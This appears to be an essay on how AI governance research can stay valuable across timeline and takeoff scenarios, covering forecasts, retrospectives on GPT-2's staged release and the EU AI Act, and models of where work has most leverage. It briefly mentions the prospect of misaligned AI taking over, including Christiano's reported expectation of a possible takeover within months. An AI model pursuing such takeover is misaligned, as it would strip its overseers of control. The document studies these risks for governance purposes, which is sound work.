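# Designing AI governance research that stays valuable across timeline and takeoff scenarios

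## What do timelines and takeoff speed mean, and why do they matter for governance research?

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Its practitioners work in universities, think tanks, charities, AI companies and governments. Some design policies, such as a rule that developers must report dangerous incidents. Lawyers work out what existing statutes allow, for instance whether a government could order a company to stop training a model. Forecasters estimate what AI will be able to do and when. The field also trains advisers for ministries and legislatures, and it supplies people and plans for institutions such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The field is new, though it now has hundreds of practitioners. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*,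 an essay from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was then trying to found.

The value of a piece of AI governance research depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives and how quickly it improves afterwards. A *timeline* is the time until AI reaches a named threshold. One common threshold is *transformative AI*, which is AI capable enough to change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did. Another is the full automation of AI research. Many forecasters use *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a looser term for AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work.

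*Takeoff* is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. The usual explanation for how a fast takeoff could happen is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI capability grows very rapidly because AI does the work of improving AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, contrasts two ways of measuring takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would mean very fast growth by historical standards.

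*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into actual use across the economy and government. It can lag far behind capability, and forecasters who ignore the lag misunderstand each other. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### Four worlds

Timelines describe when AI will cross a threshold, and takeoff speed describes how fast things change after that. Davidson (2026) separates the two in *Updates from METR report*. He takes new evidence on AI-assisted research as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research soon, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Either belief can be true without the other, so there are four combinations. The dates below are illustrative, and the threshold throughout is the full automation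 of AI research.

Suppose a company crosses the threshold early in 2028 and by autumn has systems far beyond human ability. Ord expects that transformative AI arriving this soon would arrive in a world much like today's, probably with the same US president, leading companies and main technologies. The laws that apply would be those already in force that January. Officials may learn of the jump only after it has happened.

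In a slower takeoff starting from the same date, the company still automates its research in 2028, but shortages of chips and of data from outside AI research hold back the gains, and AI far beyond human ability does not appear until about 2040. Legislators see many generations of models before then, so they have time to pass a law, watch it fail and amend it.

With a long timeline, advanced AI would arrive in a different world from today's. In Ord's sketch of 2035, today's leading companies may have collapsed after a bubble burst, China may have built a strong chip industry after thirteen years of export controls, and unemployment may be in double figures. If a new kind of system then automated AI research and surpassed human ability within weeks, governments would face an emergency involving companies and technologies that nobody in 2026 had written rules for.

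In the remaining world, timelines are long and takeoff is slow. People remain necessary for AI research until the 2050s, and AI capability then increases over decades. Industries might adopt AI much as American factories adopted electricity, with productivity rising across the sector two to four decades after the first adoption. Courts build up case law, and regulators proceed one industry at a time.

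A team of civil servants who can competently test an AI system would be useful in all four scenarios, so building one is *scenario-robust* work, meaning that it keeps a good part of its value in every scenario considered. A detailed plan for the first month of an intelligence explosion, written around the companies that lead in 2026, is *premise-dependent*. It could be very valuable if AI research becomes fully automatic in 2028 and takeoff is fast. Much of the plan would need rewriting if the same events came in 2035, and it would not apply if takeoff lasted twelve years, because the changes would not be concentrated in a single month.

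Assumptions about timing also shape what people recommend. RAND ran wargames on AGI in 2024, and the participants' policy advice varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that the date is between 3 and 100 years away.

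Ord also reproduces the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid, AI-driven progress that made him a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo's threshold was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of AI passing the threshold by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord suggests that a sensible policymaker would conclude that such AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside even that range.

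Surveys of AI researchers give later dates. In the most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, from 2023, the median estimate for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of human labour it was 2116. A survey one year earlier gave 2060 and 2164. The 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding thresholds in the 2023 survey suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The respondents also answered three years ago, before most of the progress that has since led other forecasters to revise their estimates.

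The newest figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development.

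These forecasts change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's August update, Brendan Halstead gave that milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 in the same update.

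METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason they changed their minds in November. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic is a leading AI developer. As of December 2026, AI does enough of the work of building its successors to change the pace of progress. Capability at Anthropic has improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises METR's view that automation is probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace continues. Long, messy projects remain harder for AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate, by factors of 33 and 41, the length of real research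 tasks that AI can finish at 80% reliability.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's case, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But the estimate surprised even people who expected fast progress. Lifland and colleagues interpreted it as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

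### Three disputes behind the dates

Agreeing on definitions would resolve some of this disagreement, but much would remain, because people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three disputes.

One is about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Today's leading systems are large neural networks whose performance has improved in a regular way as developers add data and *compute*, the computing hardware and processing used to train and run them. Researchers who think scaling is enough point out that this pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for it to fail at any particular size. Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that these systems lack a model of the world and the ability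 to plan, and that more compute will not supply either. Harsher critics argue that current systems cannot invent the designs that would replace them, so people will have to make the breakthrough. The RAND review also criticizes current methods for brittle reasoning, but it relies on a 2024 study, which is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Developers may also use up the stock of high-quality public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032, and how far machine-made text can replace it is unsettled. People who think scaling is enough tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while those who think deep learning has fundamental limits may expect it in the 2050s or later.

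People who agree on all of that can still disagree about how quickly AI will diffuse. Diffusion could be fast, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help organisations adopt it, which electric motors could not do. But regulation, liability, the time it takes to reorganise firms, and the need for robots and factories for physical work could all slow it. Denmark's labour market showed minimal effects from AI up to early 2024. That is consistent with both permanently slow diffusion and the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy, so it is weak evidence for either.

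Measurements of how useful AI is to its own developers also have problems. In a METR trial using early-2025 tools, experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Anthropic's staff now estimate that internal models speed them up about 12-fold. The tools are now far better, but the trial is a reason to want evidence beyond people's impressions of their own productivity.

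The takeoff debate is about how fast AI will improve once it does AI research. In the gradual view, AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and the effects of each stage will be visible in the world before the next begins. In the rapid view, a feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a company's laboratory, where outsiders would see little of it. Others expect bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory to delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI research is fully automated.

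Cotra's reasoning about the METR result shows why the rapid view has gained support. In her model, capability is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If AI doubles the overall pace without adding compute, efficiency must be growing perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs about 4 to 9 times the effective labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises the labour needed. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for today is therefore about 10 times the effective labour, close to what Anthropic's staff report.

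A large speed-up becomes an explosion only if each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to make the next one arrive faster than the last, even with a fixed supply of compute. Davidson treats whether this will happen as the key question. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a different objection, that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. A system could outdo every human AI researcher and still need data from medicine, law or engineering before it outdid people in those fields. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have shown it. The objection seems right, at least about what METR measured. Some leading proponents of the gradual view have nonetheless become more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, whose 2018 essay is a standard statement of that view,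 now expects very rapid progress very soon and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

### Why researchers cannot simply wait

A governance research agenda usually takes years to produce results. Ord estimates about five years between planning a book and seeing it have real impact, and he says doctorates, new research fields and careers inside large government departments also take several years to have an effect. He thinks the uncertainty about timing is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are happening, when only the bluntest responses will be left, so he advises governments to hedge against early arrival. Sarma and colleagues have a similar doubt about watching and adjusting as evidence comes in, because if AGI emerges in the late 2020s, the biggest decisions may have to be made before any of the three disputes is settled.

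A student who began a doctorate on AI law in autumn 2026 might finish in 2031. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will have surpassed the best human researchers at AI research about four years before that. By Ord's median estimate, transformative AI would still be seven years away when the student finishes.

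## What happened to earlier governance research when large language models took over the field?

AI governance researchers have already seen the technology change once in the middle of their work. Between 2019 and 2023, large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, went from a research curiosity to the basis of nearly all leading AI systems. Some of the work researchers had done with a different kind of AI in mind became obsolete, because it depended on a technical picture that turned out to be wrong. Some went unused until a new problem made it relevant again. The rest still applied to LLMs, and people still use it.

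### What researchers expected in 2018 and 2019

Dafoe wrote *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the new field, while running a centre for it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described the AI of the day as narrow, meaning that a trained system could solve one problem well but could not generalise as a person can. He thought progress would probably stay uneven, so AI might transform surveillance, hacking or weapons long before any system had common sense, though he noted that many thinkers found the opposite plausible. He wanted researchers to work out which capabilities would arrive first and whether each would favour attackers or defenders.

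Dafoe also said when parts of the agenda would stop being useful. If AI improved suddenly across a broad range of tasks, work on the order in which capabilities would arrive would be unproductive, because most of them would arrive at once. He thought questions about public opinion and domestic politics would generally matter less if AGI came within ten years of the agenda, or by August 2028. In the survey he relied on, the estimated chance of AI outperforming people at every task was roughly 10% within a decade and 25% within two.

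Eric Drexler, an engineer at the same institute, gave a more specific picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed "Comprehensive AI Services" as an alternative to the single agent with its own goals that most writers imagined. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he argues that AI research and development is a collection of tasks, and that as AI automates them, the technology improves itself recursively. This produces an expanding range of services, including one that develops new services on request, which together can do whatever a general intelligence could do. No single system has to be general or rewrite itself. Regulators could then deal with many bounded products, each with a known job.

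OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out.

### Work that events overtook

In 2023, Drexler revisited his forecasts in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a single system with such broad abilities would be too complex to be attractive. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though he saw little extra value in them.

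Drexler still judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well. Companies do adapt general models to narrow roles, and he was right that AI could speed up AI research without any system modifying itself. His examples in 2023 were modest, such as LLMs writing training data for other LLMs. METR's findings at Anthropic are much stronger evidence for the same claim. But his prediction that capable AI would come in separate, bounded pieces failed, and that was the prediction regulators could have used most directly. *Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, listed Comprehensive AI Services as one of many possible forms of advanced AI. Maas found that the most sustained attention in recent years had gone to whether scaling up existing methods would be enough. Drexler moved on to "open agencies", in which people combine several general models in separate roles that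 they can inspect.

Dafoe's questions about the order of narrow capabilities aged in a similar way. He had used Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, as an example of what AI could not do. Six months later GPT-2 scored 70.7% on a standard set of them without training on the task. The previous record was 63.7%, and humans scored above 92%. But the agenda also included a possibility close to what happened with LLMs. Among the ways broad progress could happen, Dafoe listed a "data overhang", a store of useful data waiting for a method that could exploit it, and he named the internet as one. It helped that he had tried to cover every plausible question and had deliberately not ranked them. Such an agenda is hard to refute, but it is also of limited help to someone deciding what to do first.

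In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems mainly by *intended purpose*, the use their provider meant them for. A system was high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed use such as sorting job applications, marking exams or judging creditworthiness. This works well when each system has one job, but an LLM has no particular purpose until somebody gives it one. Under the first draft, the supplier of a recruitment tool built on an LLM would have been responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, although only the LLM's developer would know what data the LLM was trained on. Lawmakers later revised the Act to fix this.

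| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules; duties follow from intended purpose |
| November 2021 | Compromise text from the Council's Slovenian presidency | General-purpose systems fall outside the Act by default; whoever puts one to a regulated use takes on the provider's duties |
| December 2022 | Council's general approach | High-risk requirements extend to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses, once the Commission has worked out the details |
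| June 2023 | Parliament's amendments | Developers of "foundation models" must assess risks and document their models; those making generative models must also summarise the copyrighted material they trained on |
| June 2024 | Final regulation (2024/1689), after a political deal in December 2023 | General-purpose models get their own chapter, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk" |

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 can explain only part of this. The Council first dealt with general-purpose systems a year before the launch, and it adopted its December position within a week of it, on a text that member states had already negotiated. Parliament's rules came afterwards, and they also drew on recent research. A large group at Stanford had coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), and Parliament's definition closely follows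 theirs.

The lawmakers kept most of the 2021 design. The final Act still sorts high-risk systems by intended purpose, but it adds a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. The lawmakers no longer assumed that a regulator could judge a system's dangers well enough from its purpose. For the most demanding tier, they used other indicators, including training compute.

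### Work that lay dormant and came back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a version about 8% of the size and called the decision an experiment. In May it moved to a *staged release*, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used each, while selected partners studied the bigger ones. It released the full model in November.

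The plan rested on a guess that better text generators would soon make large-scale deception cheaper, and on a hope that holding the model back would give the field more time. The guess was premature. In its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Holding the model back also did not stop others from replicating it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. One independent researcher announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

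Critics of withholding GPT-2 therefore had a good case at the time. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought the release plan did little in this case because others could easily copy the work, but she saw some value in the precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, wanted to set that precedent. He said the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed.

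The staged release did produce information. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version, and the average rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the medium model to 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full one. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Its work on detection held up less well. The company built a classifier that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. In July 2023 it withdrew a successor, built for newer models, because of low accuracy. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that detection would also need metadata, and the final AI Act follows this approach by requiring providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way.

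For several years staged release remained mostly a recommendation. The Stanford group proposed that a neutral board decide who got early access to a model, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's 2019 report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, surveyed release options again in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). By then Stability AI had tried a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access. OpenAI had moved to hosted access for GPT-3 in 2020, so it no longer had to choose which size of model to give away.

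The idea of restricting a model's release came back in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected partners. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 and finds much stronger evidence of risk in the later case. OpenAI had worried about misuse that nobody had yet observed, whereas Anthropic's model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to partners it had already vetted, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

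Anthropic staged its release by user, whereas OpenAI had staged its release mainly by model size. Sharing with partners, the less famous part of the 2019 experiment, was therefore the part that came back. Former OpenAI staff may have brought the practice to Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people credited on the original GPT-2 announcement, later helped found the company.

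Clark has since written about how bad the timing was. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) highlights a passage where he compares AI policy to financial trading, in which a person can be right about what will happen and still lose by getting the date wrong. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. Permanent restriction could not have worked, but the example of a temporary restriction was still useful seven years later.

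In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had been cautious with GPT-2 because it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, an assumption it had since dropped. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, replied that "none of it" rested on that assumption, as reported by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. The original announcement supports Brundage, since the dangers it lists are fake news, impersonation and spam, all of which could grow gradually. But nobody wrote down in 2019 which view of takeoff the policy depended on, which made the 2025 dispute possible.

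Work on international control followed a similar course for different reasons. In 2018 Dafoe sketched several possible bodies, from an agency that only sets safety standards, to one that verifies compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, to one that controls the dangerous technology itself. He and the historian Waqar Zaidi were studying the failed attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control. Dafoe presented their lessons in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* in 2019, including that radical proposals are possible and that secrecy makes everyone's reasoning worse. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders publicly proposed something like the atomic agency for superintelligence, and this kind of historical work suddenly became useful. Dafoe had counted the relatively cooperative relationship between China and the West as a point in favour of agreement, but by 2023 that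 premise had failed.

### Work that carried over

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an April 2020 report by Brundage, Shahar Avin and dozens of colleagues, assumed very little about how AI would work. It started from the premise that outsiders usually cannot check the safety claims developers make about their systems. The report recommended ten ways to make such claims verifiable, including third-party audits, *red teaming* (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), shared records of incidents, and precise measurement of the compute a project uses.

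All of these still make sense for LLMs, and several are now routine or compulsory. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the sort of outside check the report called for, but Anthropic's redactions show that the problem Brundage and colleagues described persists. Someone working on it today would start from the Act, its code of practice, and the methods of evaluators such as METR.

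Compute has become more central to AI governance since 2018, when Dafoe listed it first among the inputs to AI progress that researchers should measure. He cited an estimate that the compute behind leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous five years. That figure is out of date, but tracking compute became part of forecasting and then of law. This was partly luck, because LLMs improved when developers used far more compute on them. If the breakthrough had been an algorithm that ran on a desktop computer, research on measuring compute would probably have been overtaken too. A line of work is therefore not scenario-robust just because it survived one change of technology.

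Researchers kept running expert surveys even though Dafoe warned in 2018 that the respondents had no known record of accurate forecasting. The answers did not last, as the median forecast dates shifted sharply from one year to the next. Repeated surveys at least record how expert opinion changes, which a single forecast cannot. Maas's review lists surveys as one line of evidence among many, beside growth trends, prediction markets and estimates of the compute that transformative AI would need, which seems about the right weight to give them.

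Researchers from the earlier period also moved into senior roles. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, Dafoe recalled who had passed through his centre. Jade Leung, who worked closely with him there, went on to lead a governance team at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. Dafoe himself left for Google DeepMind in 2021, where he directs frontier safety and governance. These careers fit his 2020 argument that research is valuable largely for the expertise and other assets it builds. But a founder naturally remembers the successes, and the field was growing so fast that almost anyone who joined early would have had good opportunities, whether or not their first project was useful.

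Clark is more self-critical in his 2024 retrospective, which *GPT2 five years on* quotes at length. He had become wary of proposals built around one confident view of the future, including licences to develop AI and a worldwide halt. He argued that governments rarely give back powers, so a policy based on a mistaken premise could leave a permanent institution behind. He preferred to push a few ideas that would be good in every future. One he still trusted was that governments should monitor what AI can do and how it spreads through society. OpenAI had recommended this near the end of its GPT-2 announcement, in a passage Clark said he had forgotten.

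By then Clark worked at Anthropic, which licensing would have constrained, so his dislike of licences carries less weight than his support for monitoring. His view of monitoring has held up well. Governments have since set up institutes to test advanced models. Such testing would also have been useful in 2019, when hardly any government did it.

### How far these cases can be trusted

On this evidence, little of the research became worthless, and even the clearest failures produced something of use. But the cases are few and were chosen with hindsight. People write retrospectives about projects that became famous, and rarely about obscure work such as a little-read 2018 memo on narrow AI, whose author may have left the field. Maas estimated that his review captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, partly because so much of it was unpublished. If unpublished work is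 also more likely to have failed, the available record overstates how well the research held up. A fairer test would start with everything that governance researchers produced in 2018 and trace what happened to each item.

The three fates also depend on when one looks. In 2024 staged release might have counted as overtaken, but two years later it was back in use. Drexler's bounded services could also return, for example if regulators permitted only systems with narrow jobs. Work that is still in use was not necessarily the best choice at the time. The researchers who studied publication norms in 2019 could have spent that year on rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission badly needed two years later. None of the retrospectives estimates the value of the work that was passed over.

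The cases are even weaker evidence about takeoff. LLMs changed what kind of thing AI was, but slowly enough for people to react. Nearly four years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and more than two and a half between the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021 and the political deal. That gave European lawmakers time to find a gap in the text and fill it before the law applied to anyone. If AI had gone from GPT-2 to far beyond human ability in a few months, the first draft would not yet have existed.

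## Which scenario gives governance work the most influence?

Governance researchers have to choose which scenario to work on without knowing which one is coming. The value of working on a scenario is its probability multiplied by the *leverage* of the work, which is how much good a given effort does if that scenario happens. The most likely scenario is therefore not always the best one to work on.

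Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team gives a fast takeoff in 2028 a 20% chance and a slow takeoff in the 2040s an 80% chance. A year of work aimed at the 2028 scenario would cut the risk of catastrophe in that scenario by 0.5 percentage points, because few other people have time to help. A year aimed at the 2040s would cut the risk there by only 0.1 points, because thousands of people will be working on the same problem. Preparing for 2028 is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 points and preparing for the 2040s is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the team should prepare for 2028 even though it considers that scenario unlikely. If its plan for 2028 would also cut risk by 0.05 points in the 2040s, that adds another 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, since a project's total value is the sum of its expected benefits across all scenarios.

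Most debate about timelines concerns their probabilities. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that leverage has had far less attention. Leverage is also harder to estimate because it depends on what everyone else will do.

### The 2014 argument

Cotton-Barratt and Ord made an early version of this argument in a short 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, giving three reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. First, people who work on AI safety before takeoff do not know what form AI will take, so some of their work will turn out to be useless. A slow takeoff would give them time to see the threat more clearly, which could make their work several times more valuable. Second, many more people would join them. Public concern might match or exceed concern about climate change, and total safety work might grow perhaps hundreds of times over. Third, a slow takeoff would probably leave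 several competing AI developers, so a single failure would be less likely to determine the overall outcome. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure, however, whether having many developers was good overall.

If a slow takeoff would bring a lot of better-informed safety work later, a little extra work now would make little difference in that scenario. In a fast takeoff, today's work may be a large share of all the safety work anyone ever does. Direct safety research should therefore concentrate on fast takeoff. But a slow takeoff is safer, so anyone who can influence the speed should generally try to reduce it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that technical researchers may reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but that people choosing a strategy should not, because their choices may affect how likely it is.

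Let *p* be the chance of a fast takeoff, *F* the chance of a good outcome if takeoff is fast, and *S* the chance of a good outcome if it is slow. The overall chance of a good outcome is *pF* + (1 − *p*)*S*. Technical work raises *F* or *S*. Strategy can also lower *p*, and lowering it by *d* adds *d* × (*S* − *F*) to the overall chance. If *F* is 40% and *S* is 70%, a policy that makes fast takeoff 5 points less likely adds 1.5 points. With *p* at 50%, a technical result would have to raise *F* by 3 points to do as much. People who assume a fast takeoff set *p* to 1, so they overlook the value of lowering it.

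Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example in which this mistake could reverse a decision. People worried about AI safety had argued against building "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the brain, because it would be hard to understand and control. That is a good reason to avoid it if takeoff is going to be fast. But an AI that is hard to understand may also find it hard to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought people should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI.

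Some governance research takes the speed of takeoff as given. For example, a plan for how a ministry should respond in the week after a company reports runaway progress can assume a fast takeoff. Other research tries to change the speed, including much of the prominent work of 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July, recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was for development to take many years, maybe a decade, "as opposed to just a single year".

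Smaller proposals could also affect takeoff speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has committed to delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. A researcher who treated a fast takeoff as settled would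 not consider any of these questions.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares the two kinds of policy directly by modeling a regulator that wants an AI company to spend more compute on safety research during takeoff. The compute can come from the company's customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, or from its capability research, which makes takeoff longer. Taking it from customers and spending it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic version of the model, and from 25% to 14% in an optimistic one. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also slows capability research. These results come from a model whose starting risks are assumed, but they suggest that a regulator could sometimes get most of the benefit without changing takeoff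 speed, at least when both policies have the same budget for lost customer services.

The 2014 argument fits governance less well than technical research in one respect. Technical problems do not get harder because more people work on them. A slow takeoff would bring more governance researchers, but also more lobbyists and more governments with conflicting interests, so the extra effort would not all serve the same goals. Early legal choices can also last, as most of the AI Act's 2021 design did. Early governance work may therefore keep more of its leverage in a slow takeoff than early technical work does.

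### Putting numbers on neglect

A year later, *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turned the intuition about scarce early work into a model. It compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years ("later"). Nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Cotton-Barratt therefore assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work, so each doubling of the work adds the same amount to that chance. The value of an extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work done before the solution is needed. If ten times as much work will go into the later problem, an extra hour on it does a tenth as much good.

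The value of soon work relative to later work is the product of three ratios:

- the probability of soon relative to later
- how relevant today's work will be if AI comes soon, relative to its relevance if AI comes later
- the total work that the later problem will receive, relative to the soon problem.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. On this model, work aimed at the "soon" scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario was much less likely.

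He then made the opposite assumption about growth, that work on each problem attracts more work. Adding 1% to everything done so far then keeps the total 1% higher for ever, and extra work on the later problem has decades to multiply. The relevant ratio is now work already done on the later problem to work already done on the soon one, for which the median estimate was 3. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes later work about 1.5 times as valuable as soon work. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models, with a weak case for more work on early scenarios. The result also suggests that work for later scenarios should be designed to attract more people and money, since most of its value comes from the work it attracts.

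The estimates varied too widely to support a stronger conclusion. The first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate for each ratio and 153 with the highest. The probabilities have also changed since 2015, when nearly everyone thought later was much more likely. If soon and later were equally likely, the first model would favour soon by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. The second figure is probably too high for today, because many people have since worked on early scenarios, making them less neglected.

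Cotton-Barratt also considered why people might avoid early scenarios even when the calculation favours them. Someone who prepares for an event with a 1% chance will look foolish in most of the other 99% of cases, because in hindsight the event will seem to have had no chance of happening. Few people want to spend a career on such work. He also saw a risk that if members of the field sounded too confident about early AI and nothing happened, they might find it harder to get attention for the later scenarios.

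### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Models based on neglect leave out what happens after the danger has passed. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the world that survives goes on to do well, and that may depend on when AI arrives. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill try to estimate the size of this effect in Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), comparing three dates for the full automation of AI research.

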